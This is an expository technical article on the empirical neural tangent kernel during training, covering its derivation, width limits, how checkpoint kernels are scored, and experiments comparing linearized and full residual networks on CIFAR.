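# The empirical neural tangent kernel during training, and when it predicts a network's test accuracy

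## The neural tangent kernel and how to score it at a checkpoint

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in steps to move the network's outputs on known examples toward the right answers. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how these steps change the outputs. For any two inputs, it measures how strongly a small weight change that raises the output on one also raises the output on the other. A function that assigns such a similarity to pairs of inputs is called a kernel, and statisticians used kernels to make predictions long before deep learning. A kernel method predicts the value at a new input by combining the known values according to how similar their inputs are to the new one.

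*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) prompted the modern interest in this kernel by proving that it stays the same throughout training in a suitably scaled network with infinitely wide layers, so that training the network amounts to running a kernel method. In networks of ordinary size, the kernel changes during training. A researcher can stop training after some number of epochs (passes through the training data), compute the kernel from the current weights, run a kernel method with it, and compare that method's accuracy on unseen test examples with the network's.

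People use such comparisons to support three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the kernel has good test accuracy. The second is that it reproduces the network's individual predictions, including its mistakes. The third and most ambitious is that it explains how the network's error falls as the training set grows. Good accuracy alone doesn't establish either of the other two. For example, two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can still disagree on 20% of the examples.

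### Gradient descent seen from the outputs

Take a network $f(x)$ with a single output and weights $\theta$, training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and the squared loss $L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights along the downhill direction of the loss:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

Each example pushes the weights in the direction that raises the output on that example, in proportion to the remaining error. The chain rule then gives the effect on the output at any input $x$, whether or not $x$ is in the training set:

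$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sum_i K_t(x, x_i)\,(y_i - f(x_i)), \qquad K_t(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The inner product $K_t$ is the empirical NTK at time $t$. The equation involves no approximation beyond the small steps, and it holds at any width. For another loss, minus the derivative of that loss with respect to the output replaces $y_i - f(x_i)$. For a network with $O$ outputs, such as a classifier with $O$ classes, each pair of inputs has an $O \times O$ block of inner products instead of a single number.

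*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the same equation in three lines and then lists what makes the kernel awkward to work with: it is a sum over every weight in the network, it changes whenever the weights do, and it is random because the starting weights are. Because the kernel changes, we need to specify when in training it is computed. The initial kernel is the empirical NTK at the random starting weights, a checkpoint kernel uses weights saved partway through training, and the final kernel, which some papers call the "after kernel", uses the weights at the end.

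Suppose for a moment that $K_t$ did not change. The equation would then be linear, with an exact solution. Write $X$ for the training inputs, $y$ for their labels and $f_0$ for the network's output at the start. If the matrix $K(X,X)$ is invertible, training to the end gives

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,(y - f_0(X)).$$

On the training examples, this formula returns the labels exactly. At any other input $x$, it adds to the initial output a sum of the initial training errors, weighted using the kernel. When $f_0 = 0$, the formula is ordinary kernel regression. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes that solution as the minimum-norm one, meaning that it has the smallest norm, as defined by the kernel, of all functions that fit the training labels exactly.

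The component of the training error vector along an eigenvector of $K(X,X)$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. Jacot and colleagues took this as an argument for stopping training early, before the network fits the slow directions. The kernel therefore affects how quickly the network learns a given set of labels. Learning is faster when the labels lie mostly along a few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues than when they lie along those with small ones.

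### What width does to the kernel

The theorem of 2018 concerns fully connected networks in what is now the NTK parameterization: weights start as independent standard normal numbers, and each layer divides its weighted sum by the square root of the number of incoming units. As the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, the initial kernel converges to a deterministic limit, the infinite-width NTK. Two random draws of the weights then give the same kernel, which depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. One can compute it layer by layer without ever building a network:

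$$\Theta^{(1)} = \Sigma^{(1)}, \qquad \Theta^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = \Theta^{(\ell)}(x,x')\,\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') + \Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x').$$

Here $\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x')$ is the covariance, over random weights, between a depth-$\ell$ network's outputs on the two inputs, and $\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is the average product of the nonlinearity's slopes at those inputs. The added term $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ comes from learning in the last layer, and the term containing $\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ comes from learning in the layers below.

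The companion theorem is that the kernel stays at this limit during training. The intuition is that a very wide network has so many weights that each needs to move only a tiny distance for the output to change by a useful amount, and over tiny distances the gradients hardly change. Zhao gives a quantitative version. Multiply the network's output by a scale $\alpha$, and suppose that the eigenvalues of the unscaled training kernel matrix stay between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$. Then the training loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\alpha^2\sigma_{\min}t}$, and the weights never travel farther from their start than

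$$\frac{\sqrt{2\,\sigma_{\max}\,L_0}}{\alpha\,\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the start. With $L_0$ held fixed, a large $\alpha$ makes the fit fast and the movement small, and in these proofs extra width plays the part of a larger $\alpha$. The argument looks circular, since the weights stay close because the kernel is stable and the kernel is stable because the weights stay close. Proofs break the circle by assuming stability over some stretch of training, deriving a movement bound tighter than the assumption needs, and extending the stretch.

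Training is called lazy when the kernel hardly changes and rich when it changes substantially. Rich training is also called feature learning, where the "features" of an input are the quantities the network computes from it. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that the scale of the starting weights and the parameterization control which regime a network is in. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* work out the effect of the parameterization. If a network of width $N$ divides its output by an extra factor $N^d$, then $d = 0$ gives the NTK regime, and the hidden layers keep learning at a finite rate as $N$ grows only at $d = \frac{1}{2}$. That choice leads to the maximal update parameterization, which practitioners use when they scale models up. Infinitely wide networks can therefore learn features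 too, and the frozen kernel results from one particular way of taking the limit. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) finds a similar division in a solvable model whose output is quadratic in the weights. Under one set of scaling exponents the kernel's rate of change vanishes as the dimension grows, and under another it stays of order one.

Whether the kernel stays constant also depends on the loss function. The constancy theorem covers a fixed stretch of training and requires the size of the loss gradient with respect to the outputs, summed over that stretch, to stay bounded. The squared loss guarantees this. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, can be lowered further by making the outputs larger, even after the network classifies every example correctly. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) trained a fully connected network of width 2,000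 with this loss on six points spaced around a circle, with alternating labels. The outputs at all six points kept growing, and the kernel moved away from its initial values.

In ordinary finite networks, the kernel changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights, and the weights move far enough to change the gradients substantially. This is why *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls the fixed-kernel theory elegant but conceptually limited. It is also why a checkpoint kernel is worth scoring. The training data has not influenced the initial kernel, so any advantage a later kernel has over it must come from training.

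### Three ways to turn a checkpoint into a score

A kernel only gives the similarity between pairs of inputs, so getting a test accuracy from it requires a fitting procedure. The main experiments use different procedures.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, used linearized training. They train the full network up to a chosen epoch, with weights $\tilde\theta$, and then replace it by its first-order Taylor expansion,

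$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f_{\tilde\theta}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\tilde\theta}(x)\cdot(\theta - \tilde\theta),$$

and continue training only this linear model. Its gradients never change, so its kernel is stuck at the checkpoint kernel. The term $f_{\tilde\theta}(x)$ is the offset, the network's own output at the expansion point. In their experiments the linear phase lasted 200 epochs of stochastic gradient descent (which estimates the gradient from small random batches), and they reported the error at the best stopping time as judged on the test set. That choice flatters the linear model somewhat. Under the squared loss one can skip the second phase and use the closed formula above, with the checkpoint's output in place of $f_0$. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, take this route, and *The Neural Tangent Kernel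 for Classification* (2026) writes the prediction of a linearized classifier in the same form, initial output plus kernel correction.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, drop the offset and keep only $\nabla_\theta f_{\tilde\theta}(x)\cdot(\theta-\tilde\theta)$. This model outputs zero for every input before it is fitted, so what the network has already learned can affect it only through the gradients. They fit the model to labels of $+1$ and $-1$ with the squared loss, using the same optimizer settings as for the network.

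Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, also leaves the offset out, and uses a maximum-margin classifier. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ becomes a long list of features of the input, one per weight, and the classifier is the linear rule $v$ that separates the two classes with the widest possible gap:

$$\min_v \|v\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\, v\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

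This is a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM). Long chose it partly because earlier work had shown that, under certain conditions, a network trained to convergence is equivalent to this classifier on the network's own final kernel. Long also chose it because the SVM algorithm converges much faster than gradient descent on the usual classification loss.

The offset affects the meaning of a score more than the other choices do. Late in training, the linearized model starts at the network's own accuracy. If the network already fits its training labels in the squared-loss sense, then $y - f_{\tilde\theta}(X)$ is close to zero, so the correction is also close to zero and the "kernel" score is just the network's score, even if the kernel is bad. Vyas and colleagues find that a final kernel performs like its network, and they note in a footnote that this would be trivially true for a linearized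 network.

The offset is less of a concern early in training because the network is still inaccurate, so most of the linearized model's accuracy has to come from the kernel. Fort and colleagues' finding that a few epochs greatly improve the kernel is therefore informative despite the offset. At the very start, the offset is only noise that averages to zero over random starting weights. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* point out that kernel regression without the offset gives the mean prediction of infinitely many infinitely wide networks.

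### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how a kernel can be ahead of the network it comes from. Let

$$f(x) = a_1 w_1 x_1 + a_2 w_2 x_2,$$

let the true target be $x_1$, and start all four weights at 0.1. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $a_i$ is $w_i x_i$, and with respect to $w_i$ it is $a_i x_i$, so

$$K(x,x') = k_1 x_1 x_1' + k_2 x_2 x_2', \qquad k_i = a_i^2 + w_i^2.$$

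The kernel weighs each input by $k_i$. Now fit it, without the offset, to the single example $x = (1,1)$, $y = 1$, and test on $(1,-1)$, where the true value is also 1. Kernel regression on one example predicts

$$\frac{K\big((1,-1),(1,1)\big)}{K\big((1,1),(1,1)\big)} = \frac{k_1 - k_2}{k_1 + k_2}.$$

At the start, $k_1 = k_2 = 0.02$ and the prediction is 0. The label could be due to either input, and the initial kernel weights both equally. Next, let $a_1$ and $w_1$ grow while the other pair stays at 0.1.

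| $a_1 = w_1$ | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | Kernel at $(1,-1)$ | Network at $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

In the middle row, the kernel's prediction is much closer to the target than the network's output because it depends only on the ratio of $k_1$ to $k_2$, while the network's output depends on the absolute size of $a_1 w_1$. Tripling the first pair of weights makes $k_1$ nine times $k_2$, which brings the kernel's prediction most of the way to the target, but it raises $a_1 w_1$ only to 0.09, and fitting the target requires 1.

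Training on varied examples can produce these weights, but training on $(1,1)$ alone never would, because both pairs would grow equally and the kernel would keep predicting 0. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, gradient descent on the average loss gives $da_1/dt = a_1(1 - a_1^2)$ for the first pair and $da_2/dt = -a_2^3$ for the second. The first pair reaches 0.3 at about $t = 1.1$ and 0.7 at about $t = 2.3$. By then the second pair has fallen only from 0.1 to 0.098, so the rows of the table closely approximate the weights at different times in one training run.

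The offset happens to make no difference in this fit, because with $a_i = w_i$ the network's own output is exactly half of $K(x,(1,1))$. At 0.3 the linearized model predicts $0.08 + 0.80 \times (1 - 0.10) = 0.80$, as before. The two recipes differ when fit to a different example, such as $(0,1)$, whose correct label is 0. With the weights at 0.7, the kernel model without the offset predicts 0 everywhere because the label is 0. The linearized model, which includes the offset, predicts 0.49 at $(1,-1)$, of which 0.48 is the network's own output.

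The same network can also be lazy. If it starts with $a_1 = a_2 = 10$ and $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, the output is again zero, but $k_1 = k_2 = 100$. Training on varied examples now raises $w_1$ to about 0.1, where $a_1 w_1$ reaches 1 and training stops. The network has learned the target perfectly, but $k_1$ has moved only from 100 to 100.02. Its final kernel, fitted to $(1,1)$, still predicts almost exactly 0 at $(1,-1)$. After full training from the small start, $k_1$ is close to 2 and the kernel predicts about 0.98 at that point. The architecture and the learned function are the same in both cases, but only the small start produces a final kernel that clearly reflects the task.

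The lazy kernel can still recover $x_1$ exactly when given both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ with their labels. It needs the second label because it weights the two input coordinates equally.

### Alignment with the labels, and labels used twice

Kernel-target alignment puts a number on that preference without fitting anything. For labels of $\pm 1$ collected in a vector $y$, it is

$$A(K,y) = \frac{y^\top K y}{\|K\|_F\,\|y\|^2},$$

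where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the kernel matrix. It lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the kernel's overall scale. It reaches 1 when $K(x_i,x_j)$ is proportional to $y_i y_j$, so that all pairs from the same class are equally similar and all pairs from different classes are equally dissimilar. Long gives the general formula for comparing two kernels, of which this is the case where the second kernel is $yy^\top$. The kernel distance that Fort and colleagues use to track how far a kernel has moved between two checkpoints is 1 minus the same kind of ratio.

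For the two-input network, measured on the four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, the alignment is $k_1/\sqrt{k_1^2 + k_2^2}$. It starts at 0.71, reaches 0.994 when the first pair of weights reaches 0.3, and is 0.9998 when they reach 0.7. Larger networks show a similar drift. Long cites experiments by Baratin and colleagues in which alignment with the labels rose during training for several architectures, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites the same work as finding that the kernel's leading eigenvectors turn toward the target, and adds that the reason is still largely unknown. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TorchNTK*, computed the kernel at every training step of a small network learning to tell sixes from nines, using 5,000 images of each digit, sorted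 by class. During training, the kernel values within each class rose and those between the classes fell.

Alignment is only a hint about accuracy. The initial kernel of the two-input network has an alignment of 0.71, yet it fits the target perfectly from two labels. If the classes are the same size, adding 10 to every entry of the perfectly aligned kernel $yy^\top$ lowers its alignment from 1 to about 0.10. The kernel still separates the classes without error, because the constant adds the same similarity to every pair, whether or not the two examples share a class.

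Label reuse affects most of the scores in this literature. A checkpoint kernel comes from a network that has already been trained on labels, and researchers usually then fit the kernel on the same labelled examples. Long openly uses all of the training data for both the network and the SVM. Neither step uses the test examples, so test accuracy is a fair measure of how well the finished classifier works, but a poor measure of how much the kernel can learn from a given number of labels. In the two-input example, the kernel seems to reach a prediction of 0.80 from one label, but the weights behind it were trained on many others.

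Vyas and colleagues write $K_m(n)$ for the performance of a kernel taken from a network trained on $m$ examples and then fitted on $n$ of those same examples, and $K_m^F(n)$ when the $n$ examples are fresh. Either measure can support a claim about test accuracy, but a claim about how error falls with more data must distinguish between them, because it has to count every label used, including the $m$ labels that shaped the kernel. Whether a single kernel also reproduces its network's individual predictions is a separate question, and the known cases where it does depend on special conditions such as small initial weights.

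### What it costs to compute

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images in 10 classes. The full kernel matrix has one row for every combination of image and class, so it is 500,000 by 500,000. Its 250 billion entries take up about 1 terabyte in single precision, and Mohamadi and colleagues report over 1.8 terabytes in double precision. Kernel regression also requires solving a linear system of that size, and the work grows with the cube of the number of rows.

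Storing the gradients also takes a lot of memory. Engel and colleagues calculate that the matrix of gradients takes 24 gigabytes for 60,000 examples and a network of just 100,000 weights. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) gives a figure of 40,000 gigabytes for 1,000 inputs to a language model with 100 million weights and 100 output classes. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) estimates that the kernel requires at least $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations and $1.69 \times 10^{12}$ matrix entries for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. This estimate counts only one number per pair of images, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

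Vyas and colleagues chose two-class problems because computing the kernel with more classes would have been infeasible, and Long's problems also have two classes. Linearized training avoids forming the kernel matrix, since each step needs only products of the gradients with a vector, which standard software computes without storing the gradients. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* extracts the kernel's top $k$ eigenvectors the same way, with $2k$ matrix-vector products.

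For kernel regression on many classes the standard shortcut is to pretend that the network has one output. Mohamadi and colleagues define the pseudo-NTK (pNTK) as the kernel of the summed outputs,

$$\hat K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta\Big[\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{O}}\sum_{k=1}^{O} f^{(k)}(x)\Big]\cdot\nabla_\theta\Big[\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{O}}\sum_{k=1}^{O} f^{(k)}(x')\Big],$$

and use this one number in place of the whole $O \times O$ block. The matrix for CIFAR-10 shrinks to 50,000 by 50,000, a hundredfold saving, and takes about 18 gigabytes in double precision. The computation falls by up to a factor of a thousand. In effect the method trains ten separate classifiers, each telling one class from the rest, and all ten share a kernel. A simpler variant takes the gradient of one output and ignores the others. With a random last layer the two versions agree in distribution, because a sum of $O$ independent normal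 weights divided by $\sqrt{O}$ is distributed like any one of them. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) still uses the one-output version on these grounds.

The pNTK's relative error is proven to shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, but only for fully connected networks at their random starting weights. The theorem does not cover checkpoints from later in training. On 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, Mohamadi and colleagues found that the pNTK and the full kernel seemed to become less similar during training, in both overall size and eigenvalues. Yet the predictions of kernel regression with the two kernels converged, and were almost the same after 50 epochs. The pNTK also had higher test accuracy in nearly every comparison, which is surprising because it is an approximation of the full kernel. They do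 not explain either finding, though they suggest that the simpler kernel may act as a form of regularization. Some of the agreement in predictions may come from the offset, which both formulas include and which gets more accurate as the network trains.

The pNTK made it possible to run kernel regression on all of CIFAR-10 at successive checkpoints, where earlier work had used the full kernel on a few hundred images. But even this reduced kernel takes more compute than training the network normally.

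## Residual networks on CIFAR, linearized at successive epochs

The initial kernel is the natural baseline for a checkpoint kernel, but it is a poor one on ordinary image networks. In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) trained the convolutional networks LeNet and AlexNet, along with their linearizations at the random starting weights, all using the squared loss. AlexNet had to distinguish ten classes of snake from ImageNet, with 1,300 training images and 50 test images per class. The table gives accuracies in percent.

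| Network and data | Width | Full network, test | Linearized, test | Linearized, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | standard | 99.2 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
| LeNet, MNIST | ×60 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | standard | 62.5 | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | ×60 | 78.8 | 65.6 | 94.1 |
| AlexNet, snakes | standard | 53.8 | 35.2 | 54.7 |
| AlexNet, snakes | ×4 | 57.0 | 39.2 | 84.9 |

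At standard width, linearizing LeNet lowers its accuracy by 6.0 points on MNIST and 20.2 points on CIFAR-10. The MNIST drop is still serious, because it leaves the linearized LeNet only about as accurate as logistic regression on the raw pixels.

Much of the linear models' error comes from failing to fit the training data (last column). LeNet has about 60,000 weights, and fitting ten outputs on each of 50,000 images means solving 500,000 equations, so its linear model can't match arbitrary labels. Linearized AlexNet has 60 million weights for 130,000 equations, yet it classified only 54.7% of its training images correctly. Samarin and colleagues suspect that the gradients of different images point in too few distinct directions. The 6,000 gradients from 600 images had far fewer than 6,000 effective directions, and the number rose with network width. The gap also depends on tuning, since linearized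 AlexNet reached 29.2% test accuracy at the full network's best learning rate and 35.2% at a rate ten times higher. These are mostly single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Taylorized Training*, found a similar drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 when using cross-entropy loss and a large initial learning rate. Their four full networks reached 82% to 92% accuracy, while the linearized versions reached only 40% to 55%.

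These results have two possible explanations. Gradients at random weights may be poor features, or a network of this size may need its gradients to keep changing throughout training. Linearizing at a later epoch helps distinguish between them because it freezes the gradients after some training.

### Switching to the linear model partway through

Fort and colleagues ran this experiment on ResNet20, a small residual network (one in which each block of layers adds its output to its input), using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They trained the full network at a constant learning rate of 0.1 up to a chosen epoch, then trained its linearization from that point at 0.001, a rate they picked in a small search between 0.0001 and 0.1. Repeating this for many switching epochs gives a curve of test error against switching epoch, whose value at epoch 0 is the test error of the initial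 kernel.

Their main plot compares four errors:

| Curve | Training after the switching epoch | Test error plotted |
|---|---|---|
| Current network | none | at the switching epoch |
| Linearized | linear model at rate 0.001 for 200 epochs | lowest reached in the linear phase |
| Low-rate | full network at rate 0.001 until it converges, within 1,000 epochs | at the end, averaged over two runs |
| Reference | does not depend on the switch | full network at epoch 200 |

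The linearized curve drops steeply at first. With a switch at epoch 3 or 4, its error is at most a third of the initial kernel's. It then falls more slowly, reaching the reference when the switch comes somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 of 200. Vyas and colleagues dispute the slowdown, based on experiments that drop the offset.

The factor of three probably describes CIFAR-10. Random guessing on CIFAR-100 gives 99% error, so a threefold reduction would mean an error of 33% or less after a few epochs, which is close to the best a ResNet20 normally achieves with full training. The factor is plausible on CIFAR-10, where the error would fall from 45–60% to 15–20% if the initial kernel of ResNet20 does about as well as the linearized networks of Bai and colleagues.

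This rules out the stronger version of the second explanation, that a network of ordinary width needs its gradients to change throughout training to do well. Linearizing the network after a few epochs recovers most of the accuracy lost by linearizing it at the random starting weights.

### Kernel velocity and the error barrier

To find out what happens in those few epochs, Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel itself. Write $K_\theta$ for the kernel matrix on a fixed set of examples at weights $\theta$. The kernel distance between two settings of the weights is

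$$S(\theta,\theta') = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_\theta K_{\theta'}^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_\theta K_\theta^\top)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_{\theta'} K_{\theta'}^\top)}}.$$

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as long vectors. Multiplying a kernel by a constant leaves the distance unchanged. The kernel velocity at time $t$ is the distance covered in a short interval, divided by its length:

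$$v(t) = \frac{S(\theta_t, \theta_{t+dt})}{dt}, \qquad dt = 0.4 \text{ epochs}.$$

In the two-input network $f(x) = a_1 w_1 x_1 + a_2 w_2 x_2$, the kernel on the points $(\pm1,\pm1)$ moves a distance of about 0.22 as the first pair of weights grows from 0.1 to 0.3. As the pair grows from 0.3 to 0.7, which takes almost exactly as long, the kernel moves only about 0.004. Its average velocity falls by a factor of about fifty, yet the network makes far more progress toward its target in the second period than in the first. A low kernel velocity therefore means that the relative similarities between inputs have settled, but the network may still be far from finished learning.

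Another measurement concerns the weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, train a network for some time, make two copies, and train both to the end with different random batches and image augmentations. They then move in a straight line from one set of final weights to the other and measure the error $E$ along the way. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its ends:

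$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1} E\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \tfrac12\big(E(\theta)+E(\theta')\big).$$

A barrier near zero means both copies ended in the same low-error region, usually called a basin, while a high barrier means the error rises between them. The two-input network has a high barrier between two of its solutions. It computes its target exactly with both $a_1 = w_1 = 1$ and $a_1 = w_1 = -1$, but halfway between these weights it outputs zero everywhere. If it starts very close to zero, a tiny push determines which solution it reaches. The two solutions have the same outputs and the same kernel, so a barrier doesn't by itself show that two networks behave differently.

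Frankle and colleagues found that when ResNet20 is copied at initialization, the error on the line rises to that of random guessing. They count a network as stable once the barrier is below 2 percentage points, which happened when they made the copies after 2,000 training steps, or about five epochs. Copies made later also have less training left in which to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test, giving every pair a full training run with the learning rate schedule restarted. The results for ResNet20 were indistinguishable from those of the first test.

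Fort and colleagues measured the barrier and the kernel velocity in the same training runs. The two fell together over the first two to three epochs, the barrier to about zero and the velocity to a low but nonzero level. Standard training schedules lower the learning rate partway through, which could by itself slow the kernel's change, so Fort and colleagues also trained the network at a constant learning rate and saw the same pattern.

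They also checked whether copies in different basins behave differently, by measuring the fraction of test images on which two networks disagree. They divided this by the disagreement expected from two classifiers with the same error rates and independent mistakes. Copies made early in training disagreed more by this measure than copies made late. Even copies that ended in the same basin disagreed somewhat, though less the later they were made. The first few epochs therefore determine the basin, but later training still has some influence over individual predictions.

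The curvature of the loss may partly explain this early phase. In a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $\lambda$, a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, the distance grows and the weights leave the bowl. Fort and colleagues found that the largest curvature was above this limit for a period early in training. The limit is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 2,000 at 0.001. A network trained at the higher rate can therefore leave narrow bowls in which a network trained at the lower rate would stay.

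### A full network at the same low learning rate

Switching to the linear model freezes the kernel and also cuts the learning rate by a factor of 100. The low-rate curve separates these two changes. For this curve, Fort and colleagues trained the full network from the same checkpoint at a rate of 0.001, which they describe as the smallest at which it converged in reasonable time. This run differs from the linearized one mainly in that the full network's gradients can still change. The nonlinear advantage is the gap between the two runs' test errors.

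The comparison also tests the theory more fairly. Training a network and training its linearization provably coincide only when the layers are infinitely wide and the learning rate is infinitesimal. An ordinary ResNet20 trained at a rate of 0.1 meets neither condition, so a mismatch could come from the finite width or the learning rate. At 0.001, the learning rate is much less likely to be the cause.

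For switches in the first few epochs, the full network still did substantially better than the linear model. A low learning rate is therefore not enough to make a finite network behave like its own kernel, even when the kernel is computed after some training. For later switches, the advantage disappeared along with the error barrier.

After those first epochs, the linearized and low-rate curves nearly coincide, but both stay above the reference error unless the switch comes at epoch 30 or later. More training at the high rate closes this remaining gap, while letting the gradients change at a low rate doesn't. Frankle and colleagues also found that a high rate helps. Their ResNet20 reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an initial learning rate of 0.1, and 88.8% with 0.01. Fort and colleagues point out that well-tuned schedules first lower the learning rate at about the time the checkpoint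 kernel becomes accurate.

The barrier and the nonlinear advantage are correlated over training time, but any two quantities that start high and vanish within the same few epochs will look tightly related, whether or not one causes the other. There is some geometric evidence for a real connection. Fort and colleagues took the plane through the weights of a checkpoint and its two trained copies, and compared the network's test error across that plane with the error of a first-order expansion around one of the three. The expansion gave roughly the right error landscape when the copies were in the same basin, but not when they were in different basins.

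Better evidence would come from an experiment that changed the barrier without changing the amount of training, and then measured the nonlinear advantage. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) did the first part in *The Butterfly Effect*. They gave two copies of a network identical batches and augmentations and slightly altered the weights of one. On ResNet20, changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier, while the same small changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. A wider and shallower residual network with a similar number of weights was the most stable of the variants they tried individually. They suggest that its training is closer to the infinite-width kernel regime, but they did not measure its kernel.

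### How much of the score belongs to the kernel

Because the linearized model keeps the offset, the match at epochs 30 to 90 is weak evidence of what the kernel could do alone. The early drop is better evidence, although the offset is no longer just noise by epoch 3.

Experiments on other networks, without the offset, support both findings. Long uses support vector machines and finds that when the kernel improves a lot, most of the improvement comes within a few epochs. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) builds similar maximum-margin classifiers from the gradients of AlexNet at successive epochs of training on CIFAR-10. The classifier from the final epoch has the same test error as the network. So a classifier without the offset can match the network late in training, but it is unclear how early this would happen for ResNet20.

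Choosing the stopping point on the test set is a smaller problem. This is done for both the initial kernel and the later ones, so it can hardly explain a threefold difference between them. But it favours the linear model in comparisons with the reference and low-rate networks, whose errors are measured at a fixed time or at the end of training. The exact epoch at which the linear model catches up, or at which the nonlinear advantage reaches zero, is therefore uncertain.

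The reference may be a weak baseline. Fort and colleagues define it only as the error at epoch 200, and they describe the network they switch from as training at a constant learning rate of 0.1. If the reference comes from that same run, its learning rate was never lowered. At a high rate, noise from the random batches keeps the weights fluctuating, and lowering the rate lets them settle. This usually reduces test error, even without a better kernel.

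A linearized model can have a lower error than the current network partly because it has trained for 200 more epochs at a low learning rate. When the full network is trained at the same low rate, it does better than the linearized model in the first few epochs and about equally well afterwards. So in this experiment, the linearized model's error can be lower than the network's at the switch, but not lower than what the full network could reach from the same weights.

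### Putting the weights back

For WideResNet-16-4, a residual network with 16 layers and extra width, Fort and colleagues also put the weights from training the linear model back into the original nonlinear network. The linear model's error was lower when the switch to linear training came later, much as for ResNet20, but the nonlinear network with the new weights did not improve at all.

The two-input network shows how this can happen. Suppose the first pair of weights starts at 0.3 and the second at 0.1, and the linearized model is fitted to the single example $(1,1)$ with label 1. The smallest weight change that fits the example moves the first pair to 1.65 and the second to 0.55. The linear model then outputs exactly 1 at $(1,1)$, and 0.80 at $(1,-1)$, where the correct label is also 1. With these weights, the network itself outputs $1.65^2 + 0.55^2 \approx 3.03$ at $(1,1)$ and $1.65^2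 - 0.55^2 = 2.42$ at $(1,-1)$. The weight change that gives the linear model its good prediction takes the weights well beyond the region where that model approximates the network.

For the WideResNet, the first-order expansion works well as a classifier but does not help find better weights. Fort and colleagues suggest that a linear approximation may capture the shape of this network's basins less easily. Their result does not contradict the claim about test accuracy, since the linear model classifies the test images well, but it is evidence against describing late training as following the linear model's path. They compare only the error rates of the linearized and full networks, not their individual predictions.

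### Second-order expansions and networks without batch normalization

A second-order expansion keeps one more term. With $\Delta = \theta - \tilde\theta$ for the change in weights since the switch, and $H(x)$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the output at the switch,

$$f_{\text{quad}}(x) = f_{\tilde\theta}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\tilde\theta}(x)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H(x)\,\Delta.$$

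The gradient of the second-order expansion is $\nabla_\theta f_{\tilde\theta}(x) + H(x)\Delta$, which changes as the weights move. The kernel can change too, so training this model is no longer a kernel method. For the two-input network, the output is quadratic in the weights, so the expansion is exact and putting the weights back would make no difference.

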